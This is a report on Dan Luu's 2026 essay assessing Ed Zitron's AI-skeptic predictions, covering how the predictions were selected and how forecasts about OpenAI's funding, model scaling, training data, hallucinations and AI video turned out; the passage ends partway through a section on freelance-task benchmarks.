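# Dan Luu's review of Ed Zitron's predictions about AI

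## The essay, its author and its subject

*How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* is an essay that the software engineer Dan Luu published on his website at the start of September 2026. Luu compares what happened with the forecasts of Ed Zitron, an English writer and podcaster who argues that the artificial intelligence industry is a bubble. He concludes that the forecasts have generally been wrong, both about what AI models would be able to do and about how AI companies would fare. He also finds the reasoning behind them wrong, and considers that the bigger problem. He accepts that Zitron may be right about something later, such as a fall in the value of some AI company.

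### Dan Luu

Luu was at Google in 2013, and programmers know him for long essays in which he collects and works through evidence on a question. In 2015 he wrote about how people underestimate AI's ability to replace human workers. In 2022 he reviewed predictions by well-known futurists, including Ray Kurzweil, and found that most were wrong and had been reached by poor methods. His own position, which he describes as boring, is that people who call something impossible are probably wrong if it is already happening. He has also written that many widely cited AI tests have flaws and that the best-known progress measure from METR, an organization that tests AI models, isn't meaningful.

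Defenders of AI skeptics often reply that anyone who argues with a skeptic must be making money from AI, so Luu discloses his financial ties to AI near the top of the essay. He owns AI companies through index funds. He also has some early-stage startup investments, with a smaller share in AI than the market has. He doesn't work at an AI lab or at a company whose main business is supplying one. He interviewed at a lab years ago and failed the first phone call badly. He later added that his employer has probably sold some data to an AI lab, for perhaps half a percent of its revenue since the labs began.

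Outsiders can't check Luu's portfolio, though he points out that public information confirms where he works. If his disclosures are accurate, he has little to gain from a good year for AI. That doesn't make him neutral about Zitron. He calls much of what Zitron says "nonsense", and he closed the tab after 90 seconds the first time he tried to watch one of Zitron's talks. Contempt can bias judgement as easily as money can, which is a reason to look at the individual predictions and give less weight to Luu's dismissive language.

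### Ed Zitron

Zitron began as a video-game journalist in London, moved into public relations and founded his own firm, EZPR, in 2013. He started his newsletter, *Where's Your Ed At*, in 2020. It gained a wide readership in 2023 with "The Rot Economy", an essay arguing that technology companies ruin their products by chasing growth above all else. He later started a weekly podcast, *Better Offline*.

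The newsletter's readership more than doubled between February 2025 and August 2026, a period in which, on Luu's account, one prediction after another failed. It had more than 50,000 subscribers in February 2025. In January 2026, Steve Rose (2026) put the figure above 80,000 in a Guardian profile, *Ed Zitron on big tech, backlash, boom and bust*, and called Zitron "something of a cult figure". By late August, Zitron (2026) reported nearly 115,000 in *The AI Hater's Manifesto*. He also appeared on the public radio program On the Media in January 2025, in *Brooke Talks AI With Ed Zitron*, to discuss how the Chinese lab DeepSeek threatened the American AI bubble, and on CNBC and the BBC in 2026.

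Zitron has financial interests of his own, which once included work for the industry he criticizes. When Longreads recommended a Wired profile of him in October 2025, it pointed out that he was still a publicist for mostly technology clients, some of them in AI. He has since written that the newsletter and podcast are now his business and that he no longer really does publicity work, although the front page of *Ed Zitron's Where's Your Ed At* still introduces him as "a PR person and writer". A subscription costs $7 a month or $70 a year. In October 2026, *AI Had Better Work Out* advertised it as a weekly deep dive into "the finances of the AI bubble", so he earns money from readers who want to hear about a bubble. Neither that income nor Luu's index funds are evidence of whether the bubble exists.

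Zitron's two main claims are that generative AI, which produces text, images and code, has little use and that its economics cannot work.

The *Manifesto* is milder about the usefulness of AI than Zitron's reputation suggests. He grants that large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) are interesting and can speed up small tasks that a person can check. He objects to using them for anything larger because they can't be trusted to be right every time, even on tasks they mostly get right, and companies now want to give them access to people's files, which they sometimes delete. He says he tries the tools now and then so as not to miss anything. One took half an hour to sort of fix a problem with his son's Minecraft add-on. Another installed a Minecraft mod and then broke several things when he asked for controller support. Asked to imagine what the technology could do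 in a year, he answers, "the same thing, I guess?"

This is weak evidence about AI in general, because it comes from one person who occasionally uses it for small household jobs. But the worry about reliability is serious, and many people who use the tools all day share it.

Zitron's economic claim is that AI's results cannot justify the spending, which he puts at more than a trillion dollars of capital investment plus tens of billions for the computing that trains the models. He argues that this spending is increasingly circular, with the money ending up at the chip companies Nvidia and Broadcom, and that AI revenue depends on very few customers. In August 2026, he calculated from Microsoft's disclosures and Bloomberg's analyses that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, accounted for about 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue in its latest fiscal year. He has even denied that AI is a real industry, and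 written that without venture capital "it would evaporate". According to Longreads, when On the Media asked how he could be so sure of a collapse, he said, "I feel it in my soul."

One of these claims can be true without the other, because a technology can be very useful and still ruin the people who paid to build it. Luu makes much the same point when he says that if OpenAI and its rival Anthropic both became worthless, the models would still exist and would still change things, and only the winners would be different. He says the fate of particular companies doesn't interest him much and that he included the financial predictions for completeness. Zitron now argues mainly about the money, so Luu cares most about the predictions that matter least to Zitron's current case. A reader who follows Zitron for his financial analysis should therefore consider Luu's verdict on the financial predictions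 separately from his verdict on the technology.

### Publication and reception

Luu says he had "no good reason" to write the essay. He had slept four hours, couldn't face real work, and saw a screenshot of a Reddit post mocking Zitron's predictions. The essay was circulating by the morning of 2 September 2026, when the Mastodon user SamuelJohnson (2026) linked to it and complained that AI had become a culture war issue. Luu has since corrected at least one item and added replies to readers who wrote to him.

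Nick Heer, who writes the technology blog Pixel Envy, linked to Luu's essay that same week in *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron's Predictions Been?*, a post that leaves the words "AI skeptic" out of Luu's title. Heer (2026) accepted Luu's findings and criticised the press. He complained that Vanity Fair had just run a soft interview with one question about Zitron's failed predictions since 2024, which Zitron brushed off by saying he had learned a lot in two years. Heer's larger complaint is that sober financial journalists have raised many of the same worries about AI spending, and that people half-remember Zitron as one of them, though his writing is far more inflammatory. He wants better critics of AI in the popular media.

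Heer also objects to the word "skeptic". In a separate post, *Ed Zitron Is Not an A.I. Skeptic*, he argues that a skeptic asks questions in good faith and builds a view from the answers, whereas Zitron fits facts to a story he already has. He was responding to the journalist Kelsey Piper, who had described Zitron as doubting all at once that AI has uses, that the uses are worth anything, that the revenue is real, and that the data centers will get built. Piper complains that someone who declares so many things impossible can no longer tell the weak points in the companies' case from the strong ones. This criticism concerns Zitron's method, so it would still apply even if some of his doubts proved right.

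Two months later, the software developer Michael Tsai (2026) collected excerpts from Luu, Heer and the Wired profile in a blog post, *Ed Zitron's AI Predictions*, without adding a verdict. The post ends with a partial defence of Zitron by a commenter on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. The commenter thinks that OpenAI and Anthropic probably won't earn enough to cover their commitments, because heavy users will move to cheaper models. The commenter also says that managers who don't understand AI are pushing much of its corporate use, and that building too many data centers could bring on an economic crisis. These claims are arguable, and none of them contradicts Luu's score for any prediction.

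Luu believes he read every major discussion of Zitron on Hacker News and on Lobsters, a similar site. Zitron's defenders most often said that critics attack his style and never his points, often in threads where someone had already addressed those points. Others denied that Zitron had made the claim being criticised, or asked why nobody was scoring the predictions of people who hype AI. Luu had scored some of those people, and notes that their errors don't make Zitron's any smaller. After the essay came out, a fair number of readers told Luu that AI models hadn't improved since 2023 or 2024, and several wrongly claimed that he worked at Nvidia.

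### Why score a commentator, and what counts as a prediction

Zitron's standing rests largely on a forecast, so it is worth keeping a tally of what he gets wrong, though this may seem petty when he is a columnist and not a professional forecaster. Rose imagines him as a lead character in some future film about how the bubble burst, and compares him with Michael Burry, the investor who foresaw the 2008 financial crash. Luu's own reason is that people in arguments cite Zitron as the man who has looked at the numbers, so that they don't have to. Very few readers will check the arithmetic in his premium newsletter, which usually runs to between 10,000 and 18,000 words a week, but they can check a record of his past predictions. The Hacker News user simianwords has been compiling one so that readers can judge for themselves.

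In *The Future Doesn't Get Predicted — It Gets Produced*, the philosopher Carissa Véliz (2026) suggests also asking who a forecaster is, who gains if people believe them, and what data they have. She was writing about technology executives and their warnings of doom, but the questions also apply to a critic of those executives. The answers can lower a reader's trust in a forecast, but they can't show how the forecaster's earlier predictions turned out.

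In this report, a prediction is a statement about the future that later events can show to be true or false, and it resolves when they do. For example, when an interviewer asked Zitron for his best guess at when the AI bubble would pop, he answered, "No later than Q2 2026". That deadline had passed when Luu wrote his review.

Other statements are unfalsifiable, meaning that nothing could show them to be false, often because they have no date or threshold. For example, Zitron said that a company would have to add subscriptions. He would be right if it did, but until then he could always say that it still will. Luu thinks the context implied "soon" and that the claim was arguably wrong, but he left it out, which spared Zitron a likely miss. He also left out Zitron's claim that progress toward AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most mental work) will never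 happen. Its terms are fuzzy and, unlike the subscription prediction, it can't be confirmed however long one waits, because it says "never".

Luu also left a third kind of statement, false claims about the present, out of the scoring. In December 2024 Zitron wrote that generative AI products had been "trapped in amber for over a year", and in January 2026 he said that models were basically the same as a year earlier. Luu combines the two remarks, which together imply that almost nothing changed between December 2023 and January 2026. Luu adds that Zitron often contradicts himself and admitted to limited improvement in mid-2026, and the *Manifesto* concedes that the models can do more than they used to.

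A failed forecast should be judged differently from a false description of the present. A careful person can make a reasonable forecast and be unlucky, but bad luck doesn't excuse a false description of products that anyone could have tried at the time, and such an error raises doubts about how the writer checks facts. Some claims are hard to classify. In a November 2024 talk, Zitron called Meta, the owner of Facebook, "kind of a dying company", which is phrased as a description of the present but can only be checked against later results.

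By Luu's reading, Zitron made fewer dated predictions and many more open-ended ones after writing that attaching dates wasn't very useful and that he would rather spell out what the bubble's popping would consist of. Luu wonders whether Zitron changed because he had been wrong so often. Zitron's stated reason has some merit, since a forecast of a "pop" means little until someone defines the word. But even a well-defined prediction can't be shown to be wrong if it has no deadline, because the event could always happen later.

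## How the predictions were chosen and checked

Anyone who writes hundreds of thousands of words about the future will get some of it wrong, so a list of failed predictions proves little unless readers know how Luu found the ones he scored. He describes his procedure in an appendix to the essay, which also appeared on Patreon as *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*.

### From a Reddit post to a scored list

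The Reddit post that prompted Luu's review came from r/accelerate, a forum for people who want AI to advance faster. It listed Zitron's best-known failures. Luu couldn't tell whether the selection was fair and wouldn't have been surprised if it was slanted. At least one item contained a mistake that made Zitron look worse, which could have been due to bias or an honest error. So Luu made his own list, reading Zitron in spare moments while AI agents worked on something else for him.

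For his 2022 review of futurists, Luu read whole books and generally stopped only when an author kept repeating the same things. He says that rule wouldn't work for Zitron, who repeats himself so much that the review would end after a few predictions. Instead, Luu asked ChatGPT for a list of Zitron's predictions, without asking for right or wrong ones, and then read or skimmed the posts it linked to.

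Repetition is a good reason to drop that stopping rule, but a weaker reason to let a chatbot choose the predictions. Luu could have read, say, every fourth newsletter and counted each repeated claim once, though that would have taken far more spare time than he had. Repetition also makes the counting ambiguous. If Zitron writes in forty newsletters that AI models have peaked, Luu could count that as one failed prediction or forty, and the choice affects the hit rate (the share of resolved predictions that came true).

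ChatGPT misread some of the posts. Luu says it had generally flagged predictions that would have been wrong under its interpretation, which he disagreed with. Luu threw those items out, which helped Zitron. But the pattern also suggests that ChatGPT's errors tended to make Zitron look worse, and Luu could catch them only where he read closely enough.

Luu then removed the unfalsifiable predictions. Tsai excerpts two that remained, which can be checked because one includes a price and the other a date. Zitron said that the AI coding company Cursor was dying and that a sale price as high as $10 billion wasn't plausible, and he set Q2 2026 as the deadline for the bubble to pop. In *AI Bubble 2027*, by contrast, he declines to write "a strict timeline" and describes how some things could go, which a reviewer can't score. Luu found that past a certain point most of Zitron's predictions were either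 like this or not yet due. Heer, in *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron's Predictions Been?*, puts that point at November 2025, so Luu's scores mostly don't cover the forecasts Zitron has made since then.

### Would OpenAI collapse or raise more money?

Luu also removed near-tautologies, which are predictions almost certain to be true whatever happens. The mistake he noticed in the Reddit post involved one of these. The Redditor wrote that Zitron had predicted OpenAI would collapse in 12 to 24 months, and counted a miss because it didn't. Luu checked Zitron's post and found that it said OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money. OpenAI did raise a lot more money, so on that reading Zitron was right, but Luu left the prediction out.

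Luu's reasoning starts from OpenAI's own projections, which had its costs exceeding its revenue. A company in that position has to raise money, shut down or be bought. Anyone who accepted the projections could therefore have predicted "collapse or raise money" with at least 99.9% confidence. Luu says he could make a million predictions like that, and it wouldn't make sense to count them in his record. Enough of them would also dominate any average score.

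This is a good argument about the claim as Luu paraphrases it, but Zitron said more than that in his 2024 articles. That July, *How Does OpenAI Survive?* listed five things the company would need to last more than two years, including a breakthrough that slashed its costs and more money than any startup had ever raised. Zitron guessed that it needed $20 billion within two years "to even stay in the game". He expected one more huge funding round and thought several were possible but "very, very unlikely". His doubt had some historical support, since the largest round of the previous decade was the $14 billion that the Chinese payments company Ant Group raised in 2018. He also said that he wasn't predicting a certain collapse.

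In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion. In *OpenAI Is A Bad Business*, Zitron called it the largest venture-backed fundraise ever and noted that he had predicted it. He added that OpenAI would have to raise at least as much again by July 2025. He also wrote that he "can't see how this company makes it another two years" without a significant change, such as a breakthrough in energy or computing efficiency.

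The next round was for $40 billion. In April 2025 Zitron noted that OpenAI wouldn't receive all of it until late in the year. At the end of March 2026 the company announced another $122 billion, as Kelsey Piper reported in The Argument's *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot*. Split into separate claims, the two articles come out like this:

| Zitron's claim in 2024 | What happened | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
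| OpenAI will collapse or raise much more money | It raised much more money | True, but nearly empty |
| It will raise another huge round (July) | $6.6 billion in October 2024 | Right |
| It will have to raise at least as much again by July 2025 (October) | A $40 billion round by April 2025 | Right, if "have to" means "will" |
| Several such rounds are very unlikely (July) | $40 billion, then $122 billion | Wrong |
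| He can't see it lasting two more years (October) | It was still operating two years later | Wrong, if this is a forecast |

One could count a miss based on the last two rows, because the July article depends on investors not continuing to pay, and they kept paying, in amounts Zitron thought were unprecedented. In fairness, a forecaster who would get credit for a collapse should also lose some when it doesn't happen. If OpenAI had gone under in 2025, Zitron's readers would have called him a prophet, and few would have said he had only made an either-or prediction.

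In Zitron's favor, he stated his qualification plainly near the top of the July article. A reviewer who scores the impression an article leaves instead of what its author wrote can count almost anything as a miss. "I can't see how" also describes what Zitron could imagine, and he attached a condition to it.

Luu was right to reject the Redditor's version, but he dropped the subject too early. Zitron's two correct predictions here were fairly easy to make, because OpenAI had already signaled in its fundraising material that it would need more money over the next year, as Zitron noted. His prediction about repeated rounds was a real one, but it failed, and much of his argument depended on it.

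Zitron has kept making forecasts of this kind. In April 2025 he expected OpenAI to borrow another $5 billion or $6 billion that year and wasn't sure what it would do otherwise. In July 2026 he wrote in *The OpenAI Bubble* that the bubble had lasted this long only because OpenAI "has yet to collapse". A month later he said his concerns about OpenAI's survival had "only grown more pressing". Each new round of funding is consistent with the forecast, which can then be made again. If reviewers set all of these forecasts aside as near-tautologies, they never score the claim that the money will run out, which many of Zitron's readers care about most.

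### Who picks

The list that simianwords posted on Hacker News shows what can go wrong when a critic picks the examples. One item is Zitron's report that ChatGPT had 1.6 billion visits in January 2024, 11% below its peak. That was a statement about the past, but simianwords counts it against him because the number of active users later grew ninefold. Two more items are the titles of YouTube videos about the bubble bursting, which Zitron may not have written. Another is his remark that AI video "won't get truly fixed just by waiting a year". Someone replied that by "fixed" Zitron meant turned into a business that could justify its costs, and that the end of OpenAI's video app Sora had proved him right. That reading is generous, but to grade the remark Luu would have had to decide whether to accept it.

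Luu's procedure avoids the worst of this, because he went back to the posts and threw out readings he disagreed with. Piper's article is a partial check on his selection. She read several hundred thousand words of Zitron's recent work and compared an article from March 2024 with one from April 2026. Her conclusion about the technology matches Luu's. Zitron wrote in 2024 that generative AI was at or near its peak, and by almost every measure it then improved faster than in the two years before. She is kinder about his financial argument. He argued in 2024 that AI companies would run out of investors' cash unless their products got much better soon, and she considers that true, though the products did get much better. Piper was also writing to make a point, but she chose different articles and reached the same verdict on the technology, so ChatGPT's list is less likely to explain Luu's.

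ChatGPT's part in the selection is harder to assess. Luu worded his request neutrally, but a chatbot that searches the web will tend to find pages that people link to and argue about, and people argue about outrageous statements. For example, *OpenAI Is A Bad Business* includes Zitron's correct but dull expectation of another funding round. In the same article, Zitron called OpenAI's revenue forecast so egregious that he was surprised it wasn't "some kind of financial crime". Luu quotes the second statement, but his discussion of the OpenAI case doesn't mention the July 2025 deadline.

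Luu could have tested for this by asking ChatGPT separately for predictions that Zitron got right, or by giving it the whole archive in date order and asking for every statement about the future.

A language model can also be biased in the forecaster's favor, especially when it grades the predictions. The writer Daniel Miessler had his own AI grade his record in *Everything Daniel Has Said About AI Since 2016, Graded by His AI*. The first version used ten grades, and readers noticed that seven of them were "flavors of being right". The current version uses five grades.

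Luu's exclusion of safe predictions also affects the result. Suppose a forecaster gets 2 of 20 risky predictions right and all of 20 safe ones. The hit rate is 55% overall but 10% without the safe predictions. Luu's rule is sound, because the 10% is a much better guide to that forecaster's next risky claim, but it does make the record look worse. The rule also depends on judgement, and Luu decided which predictions were safe when he already knew the outcomes, which tend to look inevitable in hindsight. He had a good answer to this in the OpenAI case, because the company's projections were on record beforehand. A careful reviewer would want similar evidence for every prediction excluded as too easy.

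The rule against unfalsifiable predictions probably helped Zitron on balance, as it did with the claim about subscriptions.

### What a random sample would prove

Suppose someone put every resolved prediction Zitron has made into a hat, drew 20 at random and found that none had come true. (Twenty is only an example. It isn't Luu's count.) If Zitron's true hit rate were 30%, each draw would have a 70% chance of being a miss, and the chance of 20 misses in a row would be 0.7 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 0.08%. So 30% is very hard to believe. Lower rates are easier to believe, and the usual cutoff is the rate at which 20 straight misses would happen 5% of the time:

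(1 − p)^20 = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 0.139

With 95% confidence, then, the true hit rate would be below about 14%. That's a strong conclusion from only 20 predictions.

The score depends on how the predictions were selected. If a writer made 200 predictions and got half of them right, a critic could pick 20 of the 100 failures and report a score of 0 out of 20. ChatGPT's list is presumably somewhere between a random sample and a critic's selection, but nobody knows where, so there's no way to correct for the bias. Luu guesses that most of Zitron's factual statements are wrong, but adds that he hasn't tried sampling them at random.

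Even a random sample would need careful interpretation, because Zitron's predictions aren't independent. If he believed in 2024 that models had stopped improving, he'd also expect weak sales and disappointed customers, so one mistaken belief would produce several misses. If the 20 predictions came from only 5 separate beliefs, the same calculation with 5 in place of 20 would give a limit of about 45%.

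So Luu's list doesn't show what share of Zitron's predictions came true, but it can help readers judge whether he is reliable, which may be enough for many of them. People cite Zitron as someone who has looked at the numbers and can be relied on. A handful of clear failures on central claims is evidence against that, even if a critic picked every one. How strong that evidence is depends on how central the claims were and how good his reasons for them were.

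### Checks on the essay

Before publishing, Luu used ChatGPT and Claude to check his facts, and fixed the minor errors they found. ChatGPT found all the errors Claude did and more, but it also flagged jokes and suggested more literal wording for remarks that were generally true. Luu says that such checks were nearly useless a year earlier and are now "halfway decent". They can catch a wrong figure in the essay, but they're much less likely to catch a correct prediction that Luu never saw, and ChatGPT had also supplied the list of predictions.

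Luu also thanks several people for comments and corrections. One is Juho Snellman, whom Luu quotes calling Zitron's economic analysis "absolute trash". Another, Dennis Snell, supplied one of the essay's arguments against Zitron. Neither was likely to look for predictions that Zitron got right.

Luu thinks it almost certain that errors remain in his review, because a reader who has just gone through a long run of bad arguments gets careless with the next one. He compares this to programming with a very buggy compiler, the tool that turns a programmer's code into something a machine can run. After a day of hitting the compiler's bugs, programmers start blaming it for everything, including their own occasional mistakes. Such carelessness would mostly hurt Zitron, because it leads a tired reviewer to mark sound statements as wrong. Luu says that doing the job well would take someone with unusual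 endurance, or a team whose members scored the predictions independently, and he doubts that anyone would want to spend the effort.

A reader has found one error of roughly this kind. Luu had scored a prediction as being about GPT-5, and the user @blueblimpms pointed out that Zitron was probably writing about GPT-4.5, an earlier OpenAI model. Luu reread the post, agreed and changed the item. He fairly puts part of the blame on Zitron's writing, which often leaves readers to infer a claim from hints spread over several sentences. But the error suggests that Luu could also misread what a prediction means, and his own reading decides the score for the vaguest predictions.

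### The cost of answering everything

Zitron's defenders often tell critics that they haven't addressed some point, and Luu accepts that this is usually true. He had written more than a thousand words on one small part of a single talk by Zitron, and he says he could write 5,000 on the talk's first 90 seconds. He estimates that refuting those 90 seconds would take him 30 to 60 minutes with all the facts at hand, and two or three times as long if he had to look things up. That is 20 to 120 times as long as it took Zitron to say them. This way of arguing is usually called a gish gallop, in which someone makes so many weak claims so fast that nobody has time to answer them all. In an online discussion that Luu quotes, Snellman described a similar problem to commenters who trusted Zitron's analysis. He had tried several times to refute a single mistake in a Hacker News comment, and people complained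 that his reply was too long.

Luu's estimate is a guess, but it will seem plausible to anyone who has tried to correct a long and careless article. It's a good reason not to answer every point, but it doesn't show that the unanswered points are wrong. Some of Zitron's are serious, such as how few customers AI revenue depends on. One person who replied to simianwords went further and said that only Zitron's analysis and data matter, not his predictions. To answer that objection, a critic would have to go through the analysis rather than score more predictions.

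The work it takes to refute claims is also the best argument for the random sample that Luu didn't take. A critic who has time to check only 20 claims out of a thousand will always face complaints about the other 980. Those complaints are reasonable if the critic chose the 20 by hand, but much weaker if the critic picked them at random, because every claim then had the same chance of being checked.

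## Predictions that AI models would stop improving

In *Godot Isn't Making it*, published in December 2024, Zitron reviewed what he had told his readers that year. In March he had said that generative AI had already peaked. In April he had asked them to consider that GPT-5 might not be much better than GPT-4, partly for lack of training data. In July he had worried that the transformer, the network design behind ChatGPT and nearly all its rivals, was a dead end. He then repeated the forecast without hedging: "The models aren't going to get better."

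These capability predictions are about what AI models will be able to do. Zitron gave reasons for nearly all of them, and some of his reasons were better than the predictions he based on them. He was largely right that one way of improving models was producing smaller and smaller gains, but he wrongly treated it as the only way.

### The limits of the transformer

Zitron began predicting in February 2024 that AI models would stop improving. In *Subprime Intelligence*, he wrote, "I believe we're reaching the upper limits about what generative AI can do," and put the technology near the top of its S-curve, where fast growth levels off. A month later, in *Have We Reached Peak AI?*, he said that AI could do "not that much, and not much more in the future". On 8 July, in *Pop Culture*, he wrote that generative AI "is peaking, if it hasn't already peaked". He also told readers that OpenAI had no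 secret technology that would make him "eat crow" in a few months.

His argument starts from how companies had improved their models until then. A transformer produces whatever continuation its training makes most probable, and companies made it better by giving it more data and more computing power. Zitron cited a computer-vision paper which found that steady gains in performance take exponentially more data. If P is performance and N is the amount of data, that means roughly

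P = a + b × log₁₀(N)

with a and b fixed, so every further gain of b points takes ten times as much data. Each improvement would cost far more than the last, until the money or the data ran out. At the end of July Zitron concluded that the technology could get better only "in a linear fashion", and he saw no signs that it could do "significantly more than it currently does".

He soon had evidence for part of this. In November 2024 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were struggling to build more advanced models, and that OpenAI's Orion had fallen short of the company's hopes. Zitron called Orion GPT-5, but OpenAI released it as GPT-4.5. In March 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told an audience at the bank Morgan Stanley that he saw no wall ahead. Dubach points out in *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* that Amodei was talking about newer methods, not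 about training bigger models on more text.

Zitron's description of the old method has held up fairly well. But in *Godot* he called more data and more computing power "the only ways" to improve models, although OpenAI had already released a preview of a model it had improved in another way.

OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train that model, o1, to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. The model makes many attempts at problems whose answers a computer can check, such as math or coding problems, and the training strengthens whatever led to the correct attempts. The network is still a transformer, but it can now do better on hard problems by using more computing time, with no new text from the internet.

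In July 2024 Reuters reported that OpenAI was working on advanced reasoning under the code name Strawberry, which became o1. Zitron thought that success might take "entirely new branches of psychology and mathematics" and called it "very, very unlikely", though he allowed that he might not know everything about OpenAI's research. OpenAI released a preview of o1 less than two months later. Zitron's wider point was that OpenAI seemed capable only of "iterating on GPT", but o1 opened up a second way to improve a model, even if it is debatable whether its step-by-step working counts as reasoning.

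Nobody could be sure in 2024 how much further AI models would improve. Even in 2025, the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini, who saw no clear limits to language models, urged wide margins of error in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*. It would have been reasonable to forecast that progress might stall, but Zitron usually claimed that it had stalled or was about to.

### Running out of data

Zitron wrote in *Bubble Trouble* in April 2024, "As I previously warned, artificial intelligence companies are running out of data." He was drawing on a Wall Street Journal report that high-quality text might run out within two years. By July he thought the shortage could "halt (or dramatically slow) any AI development in the near future". He wrote that the next GPT would need four or five times as much data as GPT-4, and he wasn't sure enough existed to get models past that generation.

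Many researchers shared his premise. The ADM+S Centre, an Australian research center, mentions estimates that human-written text could run out as soon as 2026. But a shortage of human text stops progress only if nothing can replace it, and the press was already covering one possible replacement. Fortune (2024) reported in June that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told a United Nations audience that the company had experimented with "generating lots of synthetic data", meaning training data that a model produces. Altman had reservations about relying on it too heavily.

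Zitron knew about synthetic data too, and thought it could cause "model collapse", in which models get worse over time by learning from other models' output. He liked the researcher Jathan Sadowski's name for this, "Habsburg AI". Collapse is a real danger when models copy unfiltered output, because their mistakes build up. But according to the ADM+S Centre, most research on collapse has covered cases where synthetic data replaces human data. In practice the two are likely to accumulate together, which makes collapse less likely.

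Reinforcement learning is another safeguard. A developer builds an environment, which consists of a task, some tools and a program that checks the result. The model tries the task repeatedly, and the program identifies which attempts worked. A thousand correct solutions to a programming problem are new training data that nobody had to write or scrape from a website, and the model isn't trained to copy the wrong ones.

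Luu says he isn't a machine learning specialist, but that he thought of a bunch of ways to generate training data within minutes of hearing what such an environment was. He assumes the labs had the same ideas. He adds that they could also have worked harder to collect good human data instead of whatever was easiest to scrape, such as Reddit comments. Better data does seem to have made up for some of the missing quantity. Dubach cites an estimate that the capability of a model of a given size doubles every 3.5 months through better data, better design and distillation, which means training a small model on a larger one's output.

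Luu may be giving himself too much credit here, since many ideas that look good for a few minutes fail. But Zitron's forecast could be right only if every such idea failed.

### Hallucinations

Zitron wrote in March 2024 that hallucinations, in which a model confidently gives a false answer, "are not going away". So far he has been right. In November 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis reported, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly. The firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, from October 2026, gave rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

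These percentages apply only to the questions a model can't answer correctly. If a model can answer 80 out of 100 questions, a rate of 59% means it would give false answers to about 12 of the remaining 20 and decline to answer the other 8. At a rate of 4%, it would give about one false answer.

Hallucination may never reach zero. Dubach reports that researchers have proved in several recent papers that the transformer's worst properties are structural, with mathematical limits that better data and more computing power can't remove. Such a limit on hallucination would confirm what Zitron wrote in March 2024.

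However, he also believed that accuracy was near its limit. In Luu's summary, Zitron argued that hallucinations would not improve, so AI would stay at its 2024 level. The range from 4% to 59% counts against that view, because it suggests that much depends on how a company trains its model. The figures all come from one autumn, so they can't show how far rates have fallen since 2024. In February 2024, Zitron dismissed a proposal by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, for a model that could say "I don't know". He thought it would become too cautious to answer. That trade-off exists, but Google's figures show that a leading model can avoid guessing most of the time.

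Zitron's better argument was about long tasks. He wrote that the problem "compounds severely" as a request gets more complex, and simple arithmetic supports this. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete 20 steps without a mistake only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰).

Checking the model's work makes success much more likely. Suppose a program tests every step and gives the model up to three tries. If each try has a 5% chance of failing, all three fail 0.05³ of the time, or once in 8,000, and the chance of completing all 20 steps rises above 99%. The gain is smaller in practice because real attempts aren't independent and real tests miss mistakes, but a system can still be far more reliable than the model inside it.

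Luu wrote in 2024 that AI could produce halfway decent code if a programmer ran it in a loop until the code compiled and the tests passed. He wasn't a heavy user of AI, and he says that anyone who used it could see ways to reduce hallucinations that few people were applying yet. Coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude now run code and check the tests themselves.

The method works best where a computer can recognize a right answer. In a legal filing, for example, a computer can easily check whether a cited case exists. That check would have spared the lawyer Steven Schwartz, one of Zitron's examples in 2024, a $5,000 fine for citing cases ChatGPT had made up. It is much harder to test automatically whether a filing describes a real case fairly, and there Zitron's complaint about reliability still has force.

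### Video

simianwords's list gives no source for Zitron's remark that AI video wouldn't get fixed just by waiting a year. But he argued much the same at length on his podcast on 15 May 2024. Zitron (2024), in *OpenAI's Video Generating AI Is Dead On Arrival*, discussed Sora, OpenAI's video model, and *Air Head*, a film of about 80 seconds that the production company Shy Kids had made with it. The hero has a yellow balloon for a head, and Zitron counted more than a dozen moments at which the balloon changed size.

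"This isn't gonna get better," Zitron said. He explained that Sora generated every shot from scratch and could not connect one to the next. It took 10 to 20 minutes to produce a few seconds of low-resolution footage, and the filmmakers using it did not know what they would get until it finished. He thought a much better tool would need more data and computing power than existed.

Walter Woodman of Shy Kids made the opposite forecast in the same episode. He had chosen the balloon because Sora couldn't keep a face consistent between shots. But he thought the technology was in its "toddler phase", expected the problems to go away, and said he had seen massive improvements since he began using it. OpenAI had given Woodman early access to Sora, so he had a reason to praise it, but he had also used it for weeks before its public release.

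Woodman was right that waiting would clearly help. OpenAI released Sora 2 in autumn 2025, about 16 months after the podcast, which is slightly too late to settle a claim about one year. Newport, in *Is Sora the Beginning of the End for OpenAI?*, criticized the company's strategy but called the videos "impressively realistic". Scientific American's *Marilyn Monroe in Game of Thrones?* suggested that Sora might be the prelude to television and films that AI generates on demand. Luu links to a comparison of clips from 2023 and 2025, and says that AI footage is now upending much of the cheaper video work.

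Zitron said on the podcast that Sora was "too expensive, too imprecise". OpenAI has since closed Sora, and some of his defenders treat the closure as proof that he was right. The closure may support his claim about expense, but it isn't evidence that Sora's output was imprecise.

Zitron's March 2024 prediction that "Sora is not going to generate movies" has held up better. AI video has since improved mainly in short clips and inexpensive commercial work, which are far from feature films. Luu expects AI video to keep moving upmarket, but that prediction hasn't resolved yet.

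### Freelance jobs and a famous proof

In July 2024 Zitron said that a "better" ChatGPT might be faster and more accurate but would not be able to do significantly more. This is the fairest version of his forecast to test, because it allows for small improvements. Two kinds of evidence from 2025 and 2026 count heavily against it.

In October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues introduced the *Remote Labor Index*, which tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid for. It measures how often evaluators judge an agent's work at least as good as a human professional's. Nearly three years after ChatGPT came out, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. A reader who saw only that figure might well have sided with Zitron.

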